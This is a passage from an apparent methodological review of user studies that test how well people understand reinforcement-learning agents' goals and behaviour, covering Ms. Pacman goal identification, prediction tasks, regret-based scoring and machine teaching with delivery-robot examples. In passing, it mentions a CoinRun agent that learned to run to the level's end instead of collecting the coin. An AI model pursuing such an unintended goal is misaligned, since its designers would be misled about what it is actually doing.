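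When the explanation was the agent's next action, people took longer to give correct answers than incorrect ones (p = 0.029), perhaps because they were working out how the action would serve each goal. The other three explanations showed no such difference, and one significant result in four comparisons is weak evidence.

Towers and colleagues list several faults in their survey. Some participants found the instructions or the explanations confusing. Each explanation had only four questions, so one mistake changes a person's score by 25 points. They checked comprehension at the start but had no attention checks later, when some people may have been answering without paying attention.

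The agents were also imperfect players. The answer key lists the goal each agent's reward function specifies, but an agent that is supposed to survive and blunders into a ghost looks as if its goal is to die. One participant asked of a video, "Did it intend to get eaten or did it just make a mistake?" The researchers suggest training for longer, perhaps 200 million steps instead of 10 million. Another precaution is to set the key by watching the agents play, as Septon and colleagues did.

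The amount of evidence may matter more than any of these faults. Each survey question concerned a single situation, whereas participants in the studies by Septon and by Huber saw at least five scenes from an agent before answering any questions about it. One participant complained that the videos were too short to judge from. So the low scores don't show that people would fail to recognise these goals after watching a whole game.

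### How the list shapes the score

Towers and colleagues chose goals that would lead to visibly different behaviour, be easy to understand, and range from intuitive to counterintuitive. The answers suggest that the choice of goals affected the scores about as much as the explanations did.

The reward forecast is the clearest case. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so a participant could identify it from the minus sign. Someone who couldn't tell the other three goals apart could still get every question about that agent right, rule that goal out on the other questions, and guess among the remaining three. They would score 50% on average, close to the score for the video.

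The participants seem to have had about that much understanding, but applied it less consistently. About half the time, they recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life. When the rewards were positive, they rarely chose losing a life as the goal (24 times in about 300), and their remaining answers were right 32% of the time, about what guessing among three goals would give.

To tell the positive goals apart, participants would have had to pay attention to timing. According to Towers, the dot-eating agent earns 1 point every two or three steps, while the surviving agent earns half a point on every step. Both therefore collect rewards at a similar rate, and their charts differ mainly in whether they have spikes. Participants who saw forecasts from the surviving agent chose "eat dots" 42 times and the correct answer only 27 times.

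Videos caused different mistakes, because two agents with different goals can do the same thing for a while. People mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that hunts pills and ghosts 46 times and recognised it only 41 times. It probably ran over an energy pill in some of the clips, and a short clip doesn't show whether the agent was after the pill. The agent that tries to lose a life heads for the ghosts, as a hunter would, but keeps away from them when they turn blue, because it would eat any blue ghost it touched. People took this agent for the hunter 28 times and for the survivor 21 times.

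People may also avoid some options on a list. Given only the agent's next action, participants chose "survive" 144 times and "eat dots" 111 times, although each was correct about 100 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to do well, and avoided the irrational goal, "lose a life". But participants chose that goal 86 times, and chose "pills and ghosts", a sensible goal, least often, at 59 times.

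The saliency maps offer better evidence of an aversion to the irrational goal, "lose a life". People's accuracy with the maps was no better than chance, so their answers mostly reflect what they choose when they don't know. They chose "lose a life" 75 times and each of the other goals between 106 and 112 times. Across the whole survey, people chose it in 19% of their answers, compared with 25% for an even spread, so the aversion probably exists but is modest.

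Towers gives another reason for the uneven choices. In nine of the 20 situations, agents with different goals had the same best action, and in five of these nine, those agents were the dot-eater and the survivor. People can't use a sentence such as "the agent moves left" to distinguish two agents that both move left. The highest possible score for this explanation was therefore below 100%, and nobody has worked out what it was.

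Each goal was correct equally often, so favouring one doesn't change the 25% accuracy expected from guessing overall, but it does change the accuracy expected for individual goals. People who ignored the next action and chose "survive" as often as the participants did would be right about 36% of the time when the agent was the survivor. The participants' 46 correct answers in 100 are only about 10 percentage points above that figure, compared with 21 points above 25%.

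The video's best result has the same weakness. People recognised the pill-and-ghost agent 69 times, but they gave that answer 153 times, so it was right only 45% of the time. They answered "lose a life" 75 times, and were right 60% of the time. A researcher who reports accuracy by goal should also report how often people chose each goal when it was wrong.

Some apparent patterns may be due to chance. With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals, and Towers and colleagues conclude that people and the neural network disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a goal. They may be right, but if everyone had guessed, there would still be about a 32% chance of the same pattern (¾ × ¾ × ¾ × ¾). The strongest sign of a real misreading comes from the agent trying to lose a life, which people mistook for the dot-eater 37 times and recognised 16 times, though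 this partly reflects their reluctance to choose "lose a life".

### Choosing the candidates

The delivery robot example shows what the list of goals and the situations must achieve together. Suppose a researcher trains three robots that differ only in their penalty for crossing mud, and shows people each robot on two maps. On both maps, the direct route crosses one patch of mud. Avoiding it takes two extra steps on the first map and four on the second.

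| Mud weight | Two extra steps | Four extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | Through the mud | Through the mud |
| −3 | Way round | Through the mud |
| −6 | Way round | Way round |

A participant who understands the trade-off and sees both maps can identify every robot. With only the first map, participants can't tell the last two robots apart, so they will average two-thirds correct at best. A researcher who didn't know this might blame the explanation or the participant for the wrong answers.

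Suppose the list instead reads "deliver the package", "stay at the charging station" and "drive through as much mud as possible". People could pick the first option after one look at either map, so everyone might score 100% without knowing that the robot's goal includes avoiding mud. Widely separated goals give a clear answer key but make the test easy. A list of similar goals can show whether people understand the weights, provided that those goals lead to different behaviour in the situations shown.

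A good list therefore needs at least one wrong answer that a person with a plausible misunderstanding would choose. No option should stand out because of something superficial, such as the minus sign. The Ms. Pacman survey had no group that saw the situations without any explanation. Adding one would help, because its members' choices would show which goals people favour by default.

### How sure people were

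After each answer, Towers and colleagues asked people how confident they were. The table gives the accuracy at each confidence level, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Confidence | Video | Reward forecast | Next action | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very confident | 60.3% (58) | 35.5% (31) | 20.8% (48) | 24.4% (45) |
| Confident | 55.9% (213) | 36.9% (149) | 29.7% (172) | 23.8% (143) |
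| Neutral | 48.9% (92) | 32.6% (132) | 28.7% (129) | 25.2% (115) |
| Unconfident | 31.2% (32) | 30.6% (72) | 28.6% (42) | 16.9% (83) |
| Very unconfident | 80.0% (5) | 56.2% (16) | 55.6% (9) | 21.4% (14) |

People were confident or very confident about more than half of their answers, and 38% of these were right, compared with 33% of the neutral answers and 29% of the unconfident ones. Confidence was related to accuracy, but too weakly to rely on.

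Most of that information came from the videos, where accuracy rose with confidence except in a few very unconfident answers. For the next-action explanation, Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose. The figures support this only weakly, because accuracy barely changes across the three middle confidence levels, and the 20.8% accuracy at the highest level is 10 correct answers out of 48, two fewer than guessing would give. It is more worrying that people felt confident or very confident about 220 of their 400 answers with this explanation, even though they learned almost nothing about the goal from it.

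Ratings of the explanations as a whole were also a poor guide to accuracy. On a five-point scale, people rated their understanding of the next action at 3.50 on average and of the videos at 3.56, although they were nearly twice as accurate with the videos. They rated the reward forecast lowest, at 3.01, but it came second in accuracy, so ratings alone would have ranked the explanations in the wrong order.

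### Comparing priorities instead of goals

Septon and colleagues (published in 2023) asked people about one agent at a time. For each pair of reward sources, such as normal pills and power pills, people said which one the agent cared about more or that it cared about both the same. Towers and colleagues incorrectly describe this earlier study as one in which people chose the better of two agents trained on different rewards. Huber and colleagues, not Septon and colleagues, had people choose between agents.

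Comparing priorities allows partial credit. Someone who knows that an agent puts speed first, but has the other two rewards in the wrong order, gets two of the three comparisons right. In goal identification, the same person gets full marks if only one goal on the list puts speed first, and may get nothing if two do. But comparisons require every agent to have the same reward sources in different proportions, so they can't easily include a goal like losing a life.

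Septon and colleagues analysed answers from 127 people about driving agents and from 159 people about Pacman agents. Some people saw summaries, which pick out moments when the agent's choice matters a lot, and others saw moments sampled at random. Half the groups also saw reward bars. The bars improved accuracy in both environments, but the summaries on their own helped only in Pacman.

People found small differences between rewards much harder to identify. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time with summaries and bars, 44% with random moments and bars, 26% with summaries alone and 18% with random moments alone. Septon and colleagues offered three answers to each question, so guessing would give about 33%. The 18% score suggests that people drew conclusions from what they saw and that these were usually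 wrong.

The Pacman agent trained to value blue ghosts produced a similar result. Its estimates for blue ghosts and normal pills were close, and only 12% of the people who saw random moments without bars recognised that it put ghosts first. A list of whole goals could hide this kind of mistake if none of the wrong options matched it.

### Recognising a goal and naming it

Picking the right goal from a list is easier than coming up with it. A person can eliminate the other options, as with the minus sign, or recognise that a description fits when they read it. The list also suggests goals that people might not think of themselves. Someone who watches Ms. Pacman run into a ghost will probably think that the agent plays badly, because trying to die would be a strange goal. The survey listed this goal for every participant, but they still recognised it in fewer than half of the videos. They would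 presumably have recognised it less often without the list.

Viewers would get the same help in CoinRun, where the agent learned to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of collecting the coin. A viewer who has seen only ordinary levels might never think of this goal. If the list includes "reach the right-hand end", the researcher has already done the hardest part for them, which is coming up with that possibility.

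But a list can also make people seem to understand less than they do. Someone may describe the agent's behaviour well in a way that fits none of the options, or fits two of them equally well. For example, a person who thinks the dot-eating agent "clears the maze and takes whatever is in the way" has a fair account of its behaviour, but could easily choose the wrong answer, "pills and ghosts".

How much this matters depends on the use. Towers and colleagues present their test as a simulation of debugging. An engineer sometimes has a short list of possible answers, for instance when deciding which of four trained agents is running on a robot. More often, the engineer knows what the agent was meant to do and wants to know what it is doing instead. There is then no list to choose from, and anyone who wrote one might leave out the true answer. Auditors who search a model for a hidden objective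 have the same problem.

A direct comparison would be simple to run. People would describe the agent's goal in their own words, then choose from the list, and coders who did not know their choices would match each description to a candidate goal. Septon and colleagues collected nearly all the data this requires. They asked people to describe Pacman's strategy briefly before asking about pills and ghosts, but they report no score for the descriptions.

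## Asking people to predict or demonstrate the agent's behaviour

A pedestrian who meets the delivery robot on a narrow pavement needs to know which way it will go, but doesn't need to pick its goal from a list. Researchers test this kind of knowledge by asking people to predict the agent's next action, choose the trajectory it would take, or carry out the task as it would. The researchers get the correct answers by running the agent or by using a program that computes its best trajectory.

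### How far ahead to ask

Gyevnar and Towers arrange tests by time span. In the shortest tests, a person sees a situation and predicts the agent's next action, such as a left turn. These tests work in almost any environment and are easy to prepare, because the researcher only has to record what the agent does in a set of situations. The researcher can also ask for the next several actions, or for the action the agent would rank worst.

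Gyevnar and Towers list several drawbacks of the test besides how little one action reveals about an agent's goal. A car with continuous steering has too many possible actions to list, so people must choose from a selection. Researchers can't use the test on explanations that mention the next action. The answer may also be easy to guess. When the destination is straight ahead and the floor is clean, the delivery robot moves forward whatever its penalty for mud. If eight questions out of ten are like this, and someone guesses randomly among four directions on the other two, they will average 85%.

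A middle option is to ask for the agent's next sub-goal, which is what it is trying to achieve over the next handful of actions. For the delivery robot, this might be reaching the charging station. Sub-goals are more informative than single actions in long tasks, and they suit the questions developers ask when they debug an agent. An explanation can also mention the next action or the final goal without giving the answer away. However, researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal, so they may have to label situations by hand. The problem is smaller where the designer has already divided the work into tasks. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people read explanations of how a team of agents behaves and predicted which tasks could come next. Their predictions were better with a new kind of explanation than with a baseline one. Nobody made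 predictions without an explanation, so it isn't clear how much either kind helped.

The longest-term question Gyevnar and Towers propose is about the agent's overall goal. Asking people to predict a whole trajectory covers the same span but tests what they know about behaviour. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking what would have to change for the agent to act differently. If a robot goes round the mud when the detour takes two extra steps, a person might have to recognise that it would go through the mud if the detour took four. Checking an answer is easy, but finding the smallest change that works can take a lot of computing. The test is also poorly suited to counterfactual explanations, because they usually contain the answer.

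Gyevnar and Towers recommend recording how long people take to answer as a secondary measure. They treat this as a rough sign of mental effort, so if two explanations lead to equally accurate predictions, the one people use faster is better. Researchers can also check whether correct answers take longer than wrong ones. But response times are very noisy, and a quick answer may come from someone who understood at once or from someone who gave up. In the Ms. Pacman survey, people halved their time per question while their accuracy hardly changed.

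They also recommend that every study include a condition in which participants get no explanation. Without that condition, a researcher can't tell how much of a score comes from guessing or common sense.

### Predicting before and after an explanation

A study can make this comparison by having the same person predict twice. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this with 29 university students and a simulated rescue team, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents explored every room first, while others cleared rubble as soon as they found it. Participants watched part of a trajectory without knowing which behaviour the agent followed, and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation and predicted again.

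A human expert wrote some of the explanations. The researchers' method approximates the agent's policy with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no checks, and picks out the checks that led to the current action. A language model then turns these checks into prose. For comparison, some explanations shown to participants listed the checks in fixed wording, and others came from a language model given samples of the agent's behaviour instead of the checks.

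The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the new explanations as with none (p < 0.01). For example, if people were right half the time without an explanation, they would be right 80% of the time with a new one. The study found no significant difference between the new explanations and the expert's. The odds with the new explanations were also 14 times as high as with the explanations based on behaviour samples, and 18 times as high as with the fixed wording. These ratios suggest that these last two kinds of explanation made people worse at predicting than they were with none.

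This also helps answer the objection that predictions might improve just because everyone saw the same situation twice. Readers of the weaker explanations saw it twice too, and they apparently did worse.

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark anything in the explanations that seemed false. Their marks were not significantly related to the real errors, and their predictions were not significantly less accurate when an explanation contained errors. A study with 29 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Still, it seems someone can read a partly false explanation of an agent, believe it, and predict the agent's next action correctly.

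*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-stage design for language models. People predict a model's answers to altered versions of a question, first without its explanation and then with it. They must give the answer they expect from the model, even if they think another answer is correct. The same precaution makes sense for robots, because people may otherwise describe the route they would take themselves. The measure is the change in accuracy between the two stages. It can be close to zero if people predicted well from the start, and it is negative when explanations mislead them.

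### Predicting with a separate control group

Two experiments on experiential explanations, a technique first described in 2022, had separate control groups. While the agent learns, additional models learn how each source of reward influences it in different situations. The explanation then compares the route the agent took with the one the person expected. An explanation might be that the expected route passes close to dangerous blue obstacles.

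In the first experiment, 81 people watched a red triangle cross a room to a green square. Some of the coloured shapes in the room were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. In each of three rounds they predicted whether the triangle would go up or down. In the first round, the program set which shapes were dangerous only after people had answered, so that everyone was wrong. The same shapes stayed dangerous for the other two rounds. After each round everyone saw the correct answer, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation.

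| What people saw after each round | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 11 of 20 |
| Answer and a heat map of expected reward | 12 of 19 |
| Answer and the average expected reward of each route | 14 of 21 |
| Answer and an experiential explanation | 18 of 21 |

Someone guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, so the control group learned a good deal just from seeing what the triangle did. Experiential explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation (p < 0.05), but the differences from the other two kinds of explanation were not significant.

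Participants also wrote the reasons for their predictions. Those in the control group most often mentioned the triangle's earlier behaviour. People given experiential explanations were about a quarter as likely to mention it, and wrote more about the shapes and what was safe. Two people could therefore give the same correct answer, one by extrapolating from the last round and the other by knowing which shapes the agent avoids.

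A later experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent's main goal was to obtain a diamond, and it earned smaller rewards for collecting materials and making digging tools. The researchers disguised the game's objects, turning trees into rocks and zombies into ducks, so that knowledge of Minecraft wouldn't help. The 96 participants first predicted which of two options the agent would choose. Only 34 were right, fewer than the 48 expected by chance, so people seem to have brought their own expectations despite the disguise.

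Participants then saw the answer, with or without an explanation, and made another prediction about what the agent would do next or avoid. With experiential explanations, 23 of 32 were right, compared with 9 of 32 in the group that saw only a number for the value of each option and 11 of 32 in the control group.

Part of this large difference may come from reading comprehension. A typical explanation stated that the agent had gone to the sparse forest for wood and would next prioritise building a table, making a pickaxe and getting stones. A question about the agent's follow-up action barely tests someone who has just read that. In 41 of the 96 written answers from this group, people relied only on the explanation. The group was also better at ordering the factors that influenced the agent, but this task concerned the scenario that the explanation had just described, so good recall would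 have been enough.

### Good predictions from people who can't tell two agents apart

In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) tested the same people on their predictions and on their knowledge of what an agent values. The agents move around a five-by-five grid and try to shoot a dragon, which requires a clear line to it. Trees and walls can block the way. The agent can chop through them, but the penalty is larger for walls than for trees. One agent takes longer routes to keep its total penalty low, while the other chops through walls to finish quickly.

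Like the method that Huber and colleagues had tested on Pacman, RACCER shows situations in which the agent would have acted differently, but it looks for ones that are easy to reach from the current situation. To compare the two methods, the researchers recruited 153 people and kept 121 who passed the attention checks. For each agent, participants studied ten situations with explanations, then predicted its action in ten others without explanations. At the end, they chose which agent they would use to keep costs low and which to finish quickly.

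| | RACCER | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 58 |
| Actions predicted correctly | 76.19% | 70.94% |
| Right agent chosen | 53.17% | 58.62% |

The difference in predictions was significant (p = 0.0185) but amounts to only about half a question in ten. People predicted about three quarters of the actions correctly, while someone picking at random from the agent's six or more actions would be right at most 17% of the time. However, neither group was clearly better than chance (50%) at choosing the right agent from two, so people still hardly knew which agent took costs into account.

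One likely reason is that the agents behave alike most of the time, and differ most clearly when they meet a wall. When there is a clear line to the dragon, anyone who knows the rules will predict that either agent shoots. The researchers had already adjusted their selection of situations because the original consisted mostly of moments when the agent should shoot. The study had no control group that went without explanations, so there is no way to tell how much of the 76% came from the explanations, how much from watching the agents, and how much from the rules alone.

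### Choosing a whole trajectory

When people choose the best of several trajectories, Sanneman and Shah score them by the share of choices that are correct:

score = correct choices ÷ number of questions

The chance level is 50% with two trajectories and 25% with four. Scoring is all or nothing, so someone who picks a trajectory that earns one point less reward than the best gets the same zero as someone who picks the worst. People also may not be able to see a difference between the best trajectory and one that is almost as good, which can make the answer key seem arbitrary.

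Huang and colleagues used this kind of test to find out which examples of a simulated self-driving car's behaviour would best prepare people for traffic they had not yet seen. They considered 21,216 situations on a three-lane motorway with one other car. Most are uninformative, because the other car never gets in the way. The rest involve merging, coming up behind a slower car, or being tailgated, and in each the self-driving car can choose between two manoeuvres, such as merging in front of the other car or behind it.

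The researchers chose examples with a program that predicts what a person will infer from them. One version assumes exact inference, in which the person rules out every reward function for which the trajectory they saw would not be the best. Under this assumption, a single example is enough to eliminate every wrong candidate. Five other versions assume that people are less precise. In the most successful one, the person still considers a reward function possible if its best trajectory would be physically close to the one they saw.

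After watching the examples, people faced six new situations. In each, they chose which of four trajectories best matched the car's style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct choice added their confidence rating to their score, and a wrong choice subtracted it. This penalises confident mistakes, but it can put a less accurate person ahead. For example, someone who gets three of six right, with a confidence of 7 when right and 1 when wrong, averages 3 points per situation, while someone who gets four right with a confidence of 2 throughout averages 0.67.

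The study analysed 161 people across six conditions. Those who saw the examples from the most successful version scored higher than those who saw the single example chosen for exact inference (p = 0.025). The researchers picked this version after comparing all five, so the result looks somewhat stronger than it is. The number of examples made almost no difference (r = 0.03). In a follow-up, 28 people watched eight situations drawn at random. The people who saw the most successful version's examples did not score significantly higher than this group (p = 0.23).

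People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to expect it to merge in front every time. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. An example could therefore make people's predictions worse if they hadn't also seen its opposite.

Huang and colleagues responded by adding examples until people had seen every manoeuvre. The most successful version then beat the random examples (p = 0.049), but random examples that covered every manoeuvre did not (p = 0.159). The evidence that full coverage helps is modest, but the pattern of mistakes is hard to reconcile with the idea that people infer weights from what they see. Someone who had worked out how the car weighs speed against distance could predict when it would brake without having seen it brake. The researchers suggest that people may learn the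 policy directly, or first decide on a manoeuvre and then choose among the trajectories that fit it.

### Carrying out the task as the agent would

In a best demonstration, people draw a route or control the agent themselves instead of choosing from a short list of options. This rules out lucky picks and gives partial credit for a good route that isn't the best. But people need the skill to carry out what they have in mind. Huang and colleagues decided against demonstrations because "people can drive like themselves, but not so easily like others". Drawing a route on a grid mostly avoids this problem.

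Researchers score a demonstration by its regret. This depends on the scale of the rewards, so they divide it by something to make scores comparable. Sanneman and Shah's 2021 version divides by the best reward:

score = 1 − (best − person's) ÷ best

The 2023 version, from Sanneman and colleagues, divides by the gap between the best and the worst:

score = 1 − (best − person's) ÷ (best − worst)

Suppose the delivery robot's best route takes five clean steps, for a total of −5. A person draws a clean route of seven steps, which totals −7. The worst route the test allows takes nine steps through two patches of mud, for −15. The regret is −5 − (−7) = 2, and the two versions give

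2021: 1 − 2 ÷ (−5) = 1.4

2023: 1 − 2 ÷ (−5 + 15) = 0.8

A perfect route scores 1 in both versions, so the 2021 version scores this person's mistake above a perfect route. Its formula simplifies to the person's reward divided by the best reward. When both are negative, a worse route gets a higher score, and the worst route would score 3. This happens in any task that consists mainly of negative rewards, as most deliveries do. If the best reward is zero, the score is undefined. Sanneman and Shah also planned to add the demonstration score to the share of correct choices as an overall measure of policy understanding, and a score of 1.4 would distort that sum.

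The 2023 score always lies between 0 and 1, and it doesn't change if every total rises by the same amount. Adding 10 to each total in the example makes them 5, 3 and −5, which lowers the 2021 score from 1.4 to 0.6 but leaves the 2023 score at 0.8.

The new version, however, depends on the worst route, which depends on the rules of the test. If the researcher allowed 19 steps instead of nine, the worst total would be −25, and the same seven-step route would score 0.9. The formula requires a task of limited length because, with no limit on steps, the robot could drive through mud for ever and there would be no worst total. Someone choosing at random among just the three routes in the example would average 0.6, not zero, so a researcher should report what random routes score on the same maps.

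### Imitation and failures of planning

On the earlier map, a charging station lies behind a patch of mud. If the clean and muddy routes both take eight steps, the clean one totals −8 and the muddy one, which the robot takes, totals −7.5. Two people draw the clean route. One has only watched the robot on maps without charging stations and is copying what it did there. The other knows all three weights but didn't add up the totals and overlooked that the station more than makes up for the mud.

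Both lose half a point. If the worst route totals −15, both get a high score of 0.93 under the 2023 formula, although both are wrong about where the robot will go. The drawings also don't show which person knows the reward function. The one who doesn't know it needs to learn about recharging, while the one who does needs practice at comparing routes, or a program that compares them.

On a map without a station, the imitator would have drawn the correct route and scored 1. This is how prediction tests overestimate how well people understand the reward. To detect imitation, researchers need situations where copying past behaviour gives the wrong answer.

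Planning failures lead to the opposite error, and may help to explain why better explanations went with better routes in Sanneman and colleagues' grid task, but not reliably in their colour task. In the grid task, people drew their routes on the same grid that the heat map covered. In the colour task, 47 people saw a heat map of each colour's value, then had to find the best path through a separate grid of coloured samples. The researchers attributed the weaker result partly to lucky guesses and partly to this extra step.

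Asking for weights as well as a route can help to separate the two errors. The researcher gives the person's weights to a planning program and compares its route with the one the person drew. If the program finds the robot's route and the person didn't, the problem was planning. If the person drew the right route but the program gives a different one from their weights, the result is harder to interpret. They may have been imitating, or they may have had a good sense of the trade-offs but been unable to put it into numbers.

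Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) sorted learners' explanations into five groups, including imitation and inference of the reward function. Explanations counted as inference when they referred to features of the environment, the penalties attached to them, and the trade-offs between them. Such reasoning was common, and the study presents evidence that it helped people learn the policies. That is more encouraging than Huang's results, but having to explain each answer may have prompted people to reason this way, and a passenger in a self-driving car has no such prompt.

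## Choosing test situations and inferring what a person believes

A correct route shows little about what a person believes when almost any reward function would lead to it, as on a clean floor with the destination straight ahead. Researchers learn more from maps on which people with different ideas of the reward function would draw different routes. A program can use the routes a person draws to infer which reward functions that person may have in mind.

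### Which weights fit a route

The behaviour equivalence class of a trajectory is the set of weights under which that trajectory is optimal, meaning that no other earns more. Lee and colleagues find it by comparing the trajectory with its alternatives. Each comparison gives one condition:

w · (μ − μ′) ≥ 0

where w is the list of weights, μ counts how often each feature occurs on the trajectory, and μ′ does the same for the alternative.

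Take the map where the muddy route has six steps and one patch of mud, and the clean route has eight steps. The robot goes round, so the clean route must earn at least as much as the muddy one:

8 × step ≥ 6 × step + mud, which means mud ≤ 2 × step

Both weights are negative, so mud costs at least as much as two steps. When the clean route takes ten steps, the robot goes through the mud:

6 × step + mud ≥ 10 × step, which means mud ≥ 4 × step

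The penalty for crossing a patch of mud is therefore at most four steps. Someone who has seen both routes can tell that the penalty is between two and four steps, but not that it is three. More maps with a single patch wouldn't help, because every detour on a grid adds an even number of steps. A map with three patches and a detour of eight extra steps would help, because the robot takes the detour, which raises the lower limit to 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7 steps per patch.

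The upper limit of four steps holds only if the direct route enters mud once. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a map that has two mud patches, where the robot drives straight on. If it lost points for both patches, the mud would take 6 points and the detour only 4, so the robot would go round.

### How much an answer reveals

Only the ratios between weights matter, so each set of weights can be treated as a direction, and with three features the possible directions form the surface of a sphere. A behaviour equivalence class covers part of that surface, and the smaller the part, the more a person learns from the route. A person who knows only that the robot loses points for steps can rule out half the sphere. Seeing the robot take the two-step detour reduces the remaining half to 15% of its area, and seeing it refuse the four-step detour reduces it to 7%.

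The same areas can measure how hard a question is. People can draw the right route without knowing the exact weights, because any weights in that route's class produce it. For each map, the table shows the share of a person's remaining directions that lead to the right answer.

| What the person knows | Two extra steps (robot goes round) | Four extra steps (robot goes through) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps cost something | 15% | 92% |
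| The robot also went round when this took two extra steps | 100% | 47% |

The second map is easy at first, because people who think mud doesn't matter also draw the straight route. It gets harder once they have seen the robot avoid mud, because about half of the weights they might still believe in would send the robot on the longer detour. These percentages are based on the convenient assumption that every remaining direction is equally likely.

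Researchers first tried using the area alone to measure difficulty. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021), 162 people watched demonstrations in three grid tasks and then tried to draw the best route on new maps. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour.) They succeeded on 89% of the maps with a large area, 68% of those with a medium area and 36% of those with a small one. They were also less confident on the harder maps.

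### Demonstrations that contradict expectations

The 2022 study by Lee and colleagues added a model of what the person already believes. The program starts with every set of weights that penalises steps. It samples several of these sets and plans the route that a person with each set would expect the robot to take. It then chooses the demonstration whose differences from those expected routes most reduce the area of remaining weights. After showing it, the program discards the weights that no longer fit and repeats the process.

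The older method compares the robot's route with routes that differ from it by one action. A person would have no reason to expect some of these routes. For example, one avoids a patch of mud on the way to the package and then drives through it on the way back, which isn't optimal under any fixed set of weights.

The new measure of a test question's difficulty is the overlap between the set of weights the person may think the agent uses and the set that leads to the right route. The smaller the overlap, the harder the question. In the experiment, the program calculated difficulty as if every participant had learned only whether each feature was good or bad, so a given map counted as equally hard for everyone.

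The study recruited 216 people and analysed data from 212. Participants learned about three robots, including the delivery robot, and saw five to seven demonstrations of each. The researchers told them which features counted but not their weights, and disguised mud and charging stations as coloured shapes. Participants then drew the best route on six new maps per robot, two at each level of difficulty. They got 86% of the easy maps right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. The measure clearly separates easy maps from hard ones, but the simpler measure did so about as well in 2021. Some of the tasks differed, so we can't tell from the two studies whether modelling beliefs improves the measure.

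Compared with the older method, the new way of choosing demonstrations raised accuracy on hard maps from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048) but lowered it on easy maps from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002). Accuracy across all maps did not differ significantly. Each person had six hard maps, so the gain on those amounts to less than half a map per person.

Half of the participants in each condition also met the features gradually, starting with demonstrations that involved only two of them. Splitting the results this way shows where the loss on easy maps came from:

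| Demonstrations chosen by comparison with | Features introduced | Easy maps | Hard maps | All maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes people would expect | Gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |
| Routes people would expect | All at once | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| One-action changes | Gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| One-action changes | All at once | 91% | 39% | 67% |

The only group that did badly on easy maps saw surprising demonstrations involving all the features from the start. This fits Lee and colleagues' suggestion that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. In a later paper, they add that the lessons may have moved too quickly past the early ideas. Someone who is still working out whether yellow squares are bad learns little from a demonstration that depends on exactly how bad they are.

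The improvement on hard maps probably has the same cause. These maps involve close trade-offs, and people have to revise their estimates of those trade-offs when a demonstration surprises them. People who saw such demonstrations reported more mental effort and replayed them more often.

### Learning from wrong answers

A fixed series of demonstrations relies on a guess about what people have learned so far. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) replaces this guess with an estimate that a program updates as each person answers questions.

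The program uses a particle filter, which keeps a collection of candidate sets of weights and a probability for each. After a demonstration, candidates that fit the robot's route keep their probability, and the others lose more the worse they fit. A wrong answer shifts probability towards candidates that would produce that answer. The program also replaces improbable candidates with new ones, whereas Huang and colleagues' models of approximate inference only reweighted a fixed list.

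The gradual penalty matters because people forget or misread things. Suppose someone watches the robot avoid mud and then draws a route through mud on a similar map. A program that discarded every candidate that didn't fit would have none left, because no weights fit both the demonstration and the answer.

Different wrong answers can come from the same mistaken belief. For *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan examined the wrong answers from earlier work by the same group. On one map, the two most common wrong routes looked different but had the same number of steps and patches of mud. Both followed from thinking that the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for two steps. It is therefore more useful to sort wrong answers by the belief behind them than by the shape of the route.

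The closed-loop study recruited 206 people and analysed data from 204, in three equal groups. Each person learned about the delivery robot and a harder task in which the robot can fetch a skateboard, which speeds it up but may not be worth fetching. One group saw only demonstrations. The second group also took a practice test after each lesson and saw the right answer if they made a mistake. In the third group, people who made a mistake saw another demonstration aimed at that mistake, then took more tests until they got one right. All groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests.

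| Teaching | Mean regret on the final maps |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Practice tests with the right answers | 0.29 |
| Practice tests and targeted teaching | 0.24 |

Regret was 43% lower with targeted teaching than with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027), and most of the difference came from the skateboard task. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. So practice with feedback may account for much of the benefit, and the study can't show how much the estimate of people's beliefs contributed. A group given further demonstrations chosen at random would have helped separate the two effects. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ between the groups.

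### Choosing the most informative question

Lee's program chooses what to teach next. A researcher who only wants to find out what someone believes can instead choose the question with the highest expected information gain. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) traces this rule back to work by Lindley in 1956. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) uses it for robots that learn what a person wants:

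information gain = H(w) − expected H(w once the answer is known)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. One bit of entropy is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

Suppose a person believes the mud weight is −1.5, −3 or −6, and each belief is equally likely. The uncertainty about which belief they hold is 1.58 bits. A map with a clean floor yields no information. The map with the two-step detour separates −1.5 from the other two weights and yields 0.92 bits on average. If −3 and −6 remain, the map with the four-step detour separates them and yields the remaining 1 bit.

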